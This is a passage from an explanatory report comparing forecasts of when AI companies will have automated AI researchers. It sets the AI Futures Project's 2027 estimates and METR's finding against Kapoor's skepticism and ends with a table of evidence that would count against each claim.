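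The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a stricter definition, which is met when an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

They estimate the date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they select the runs of their main model that match METR's finding, the median date is February 2027. In a typical run of this kind, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the results of InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations, so the February date deserves less weight than the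 others.

METR's report was also the biggest single influence on the new forecasts. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029, so mostly secret evidence has moved the expected date by about a year. The group's record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, later revised to about 75%. More recently they were too cautious. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of the AI-driven speed-up that they now infer from METR's report.

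The acceleration also surprised the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks it should have been obvious from what the companies were already saying. However, progress in the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes the case for acceleration much clearer.

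Sayash Kapoor told Nature in August that the full automation of open-ended research is still far off. His view rests partly on two papers written by models that newer models have since replaced. He also gave no date, which makes his forecast harder to refute than the others.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028 | In late 2027, people still have to step in during most successful day-long tasks, and agents still do almost no high-level planning |
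| An AI company could do without its human researchers in 2027 | Tests of research taste stop improving in the first half of 2027, or companies still depend on people for their main ideas at the end of the year |
| AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic | On new benchmarks that models have not nearly maxed out, progress returns to the old pace while the use of AI keeps growing |
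| Full automation of open-ended research is far off | Within a year or so, the authors of a dozen unpublished papers judge that most of the agents' unaided answers deserve acceptance |

METR's finding and Kapoor's view could both be right for years, if AI keeps speeding up the engineering while people choose the questions. Kapoor and the AI Futures Project can't both be right unless companies or governments slow development, because a company could hardly give up its human researchers while AI still couldn't do open-ended research.
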